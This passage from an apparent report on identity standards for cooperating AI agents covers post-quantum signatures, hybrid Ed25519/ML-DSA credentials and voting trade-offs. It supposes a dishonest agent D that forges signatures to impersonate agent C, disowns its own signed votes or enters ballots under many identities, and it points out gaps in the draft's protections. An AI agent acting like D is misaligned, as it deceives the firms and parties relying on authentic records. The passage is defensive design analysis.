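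They did not name the affected algorithms, so a firm whose agents sign with Ed25519, a popular conventional scheme, cannot tell from the statement whether it is affected. It can still find out where it uses such schemes and how quickly it could replace them. The US National Security Agency gave operators of national security systems similar advice three days earlier. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency stressed the ability to replace an algorithm as much as the algorithm's strength.

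The newer algorithms may need replacing too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. In November, Anthropic shared a separate result about the type of mathematics behind ML-DSA, one of NIST's standard signature schemes. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, estimates that this attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations on the smallest version of ML-DSA. That is far from practical, but the group expects improvements. It recommends continuing the move to the new standards, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and making each one easy to replace.

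The OpenA2A draft follows this advice for its portable credentials. Each carries both an Ed25519 and an ML-DSA signature, and D would have to forge both. Together they take up 3,373 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519 alone. For the 36 messages in the steel buyers' simplest ballot, that would come to about 121 kilobytes, which is negligible for four companies but could matter to a busy network or a small device.

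The protection has two gaps. Fane lets older software check only the Ed25519 signature in a hybrid pair, so the second signature doesn't protect that software. The live challenge also uses only Ed25519. If D could forge Ed25519 signatures, it could present C's genuine credential, with both signatures intact, and then forge the answer to the challenge. A standard should require both signatures in both the credential check and the live challenge. The recipient also needs its own record that C uses two signatures, or D could present a credential that mentions only the weaker one.

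Developers have been slower to adopt post-quantum signatures than post-quantum encryption. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that encryption is more urgent because an attacker can record messages now and decrypt them years later. A forged login works only while somebody still accepts the algorithm. But if the buyers keep signed votes as evidence, a later break in D's algorithm lets D claim that someone forged its votes. The buyers should therefore sign the whole log again with a new algorithm while the old one is still secure.

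Ryan advises those who already use the lattice standards to keep them for now, since a rushed change of keys could do more harm than the new result. Firms that still depend on conventional signatures have more reason to switch, but an agent whose name is a hash of its key needs a registry that lets it keep the name when the key changes.

### Requirements that conflict

Some of these requirements conflict. To learn of a revocation immediately, recipients must keep checking with the issuer, so they cannot verify credentials offline. Logs expose a lying agent by linking its messages, but users who want privacy do not want their messages linked. Checking the owner behind every vote keeps out Sybil attackers, but it also excludes honest people who cannot prove who they are.

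Cryptography can reduce the conflict over privacy. An agent could use a single, new pseudonym for each ballot, with a proof that some verified party stands behind it. The other voters would still detect it voting twice, but could not link its votes across ballots. Excluding a liar from future ballots would be harder unless some authority could reveal who was behind a pseudonym, and that authority could also expose honest users.

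The four views would probably settle the conflicts differently:

| View | Quick revocation or offline checks | Traceable or private actions | Verified owners or open entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend existing standards | Quick revocation | Traceable | Verified owners |
| Build a new identity layer | Offline checks | Private where possible | Open entry |
| Tolerate liars through agreement protocols | Less important | Traceable within each ballot | Verified owners |
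| Weigh evidence above identity | Quick revocation for issuers of evidence | Private agents, traceable evidence | Open entry |

Supporters of existing standards would rank revocation and narrow delegation first, because they focus on the needs of IT departments, which want to switch off a rogue agent immediately and see in the log what it did. People who want a new layer care most about agents that meet without a shared authority, so they would prioritize portable names and a separate identity for each running copy of an agent.

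People who rely on agreement protocols most need a standard that limits each party to one vote. They can tolerate slow revocation, because a vote among seven can still reach a correct result with two stolen keys, but no quorum is safe if one owner can register voters at will. They would also want logs that can be compared, so that they can remove dishonest voters before there are more than the protocol can tolerate.

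The fourth camp would treat the haulage company's identity as more important than that of any buyer's agent. If A can verify the delivery record, even an anonymous agent can supply it. These engineers would still need narrow delegation for the payment, because a genuine delivery record does not authorize C to spend firm C's money.
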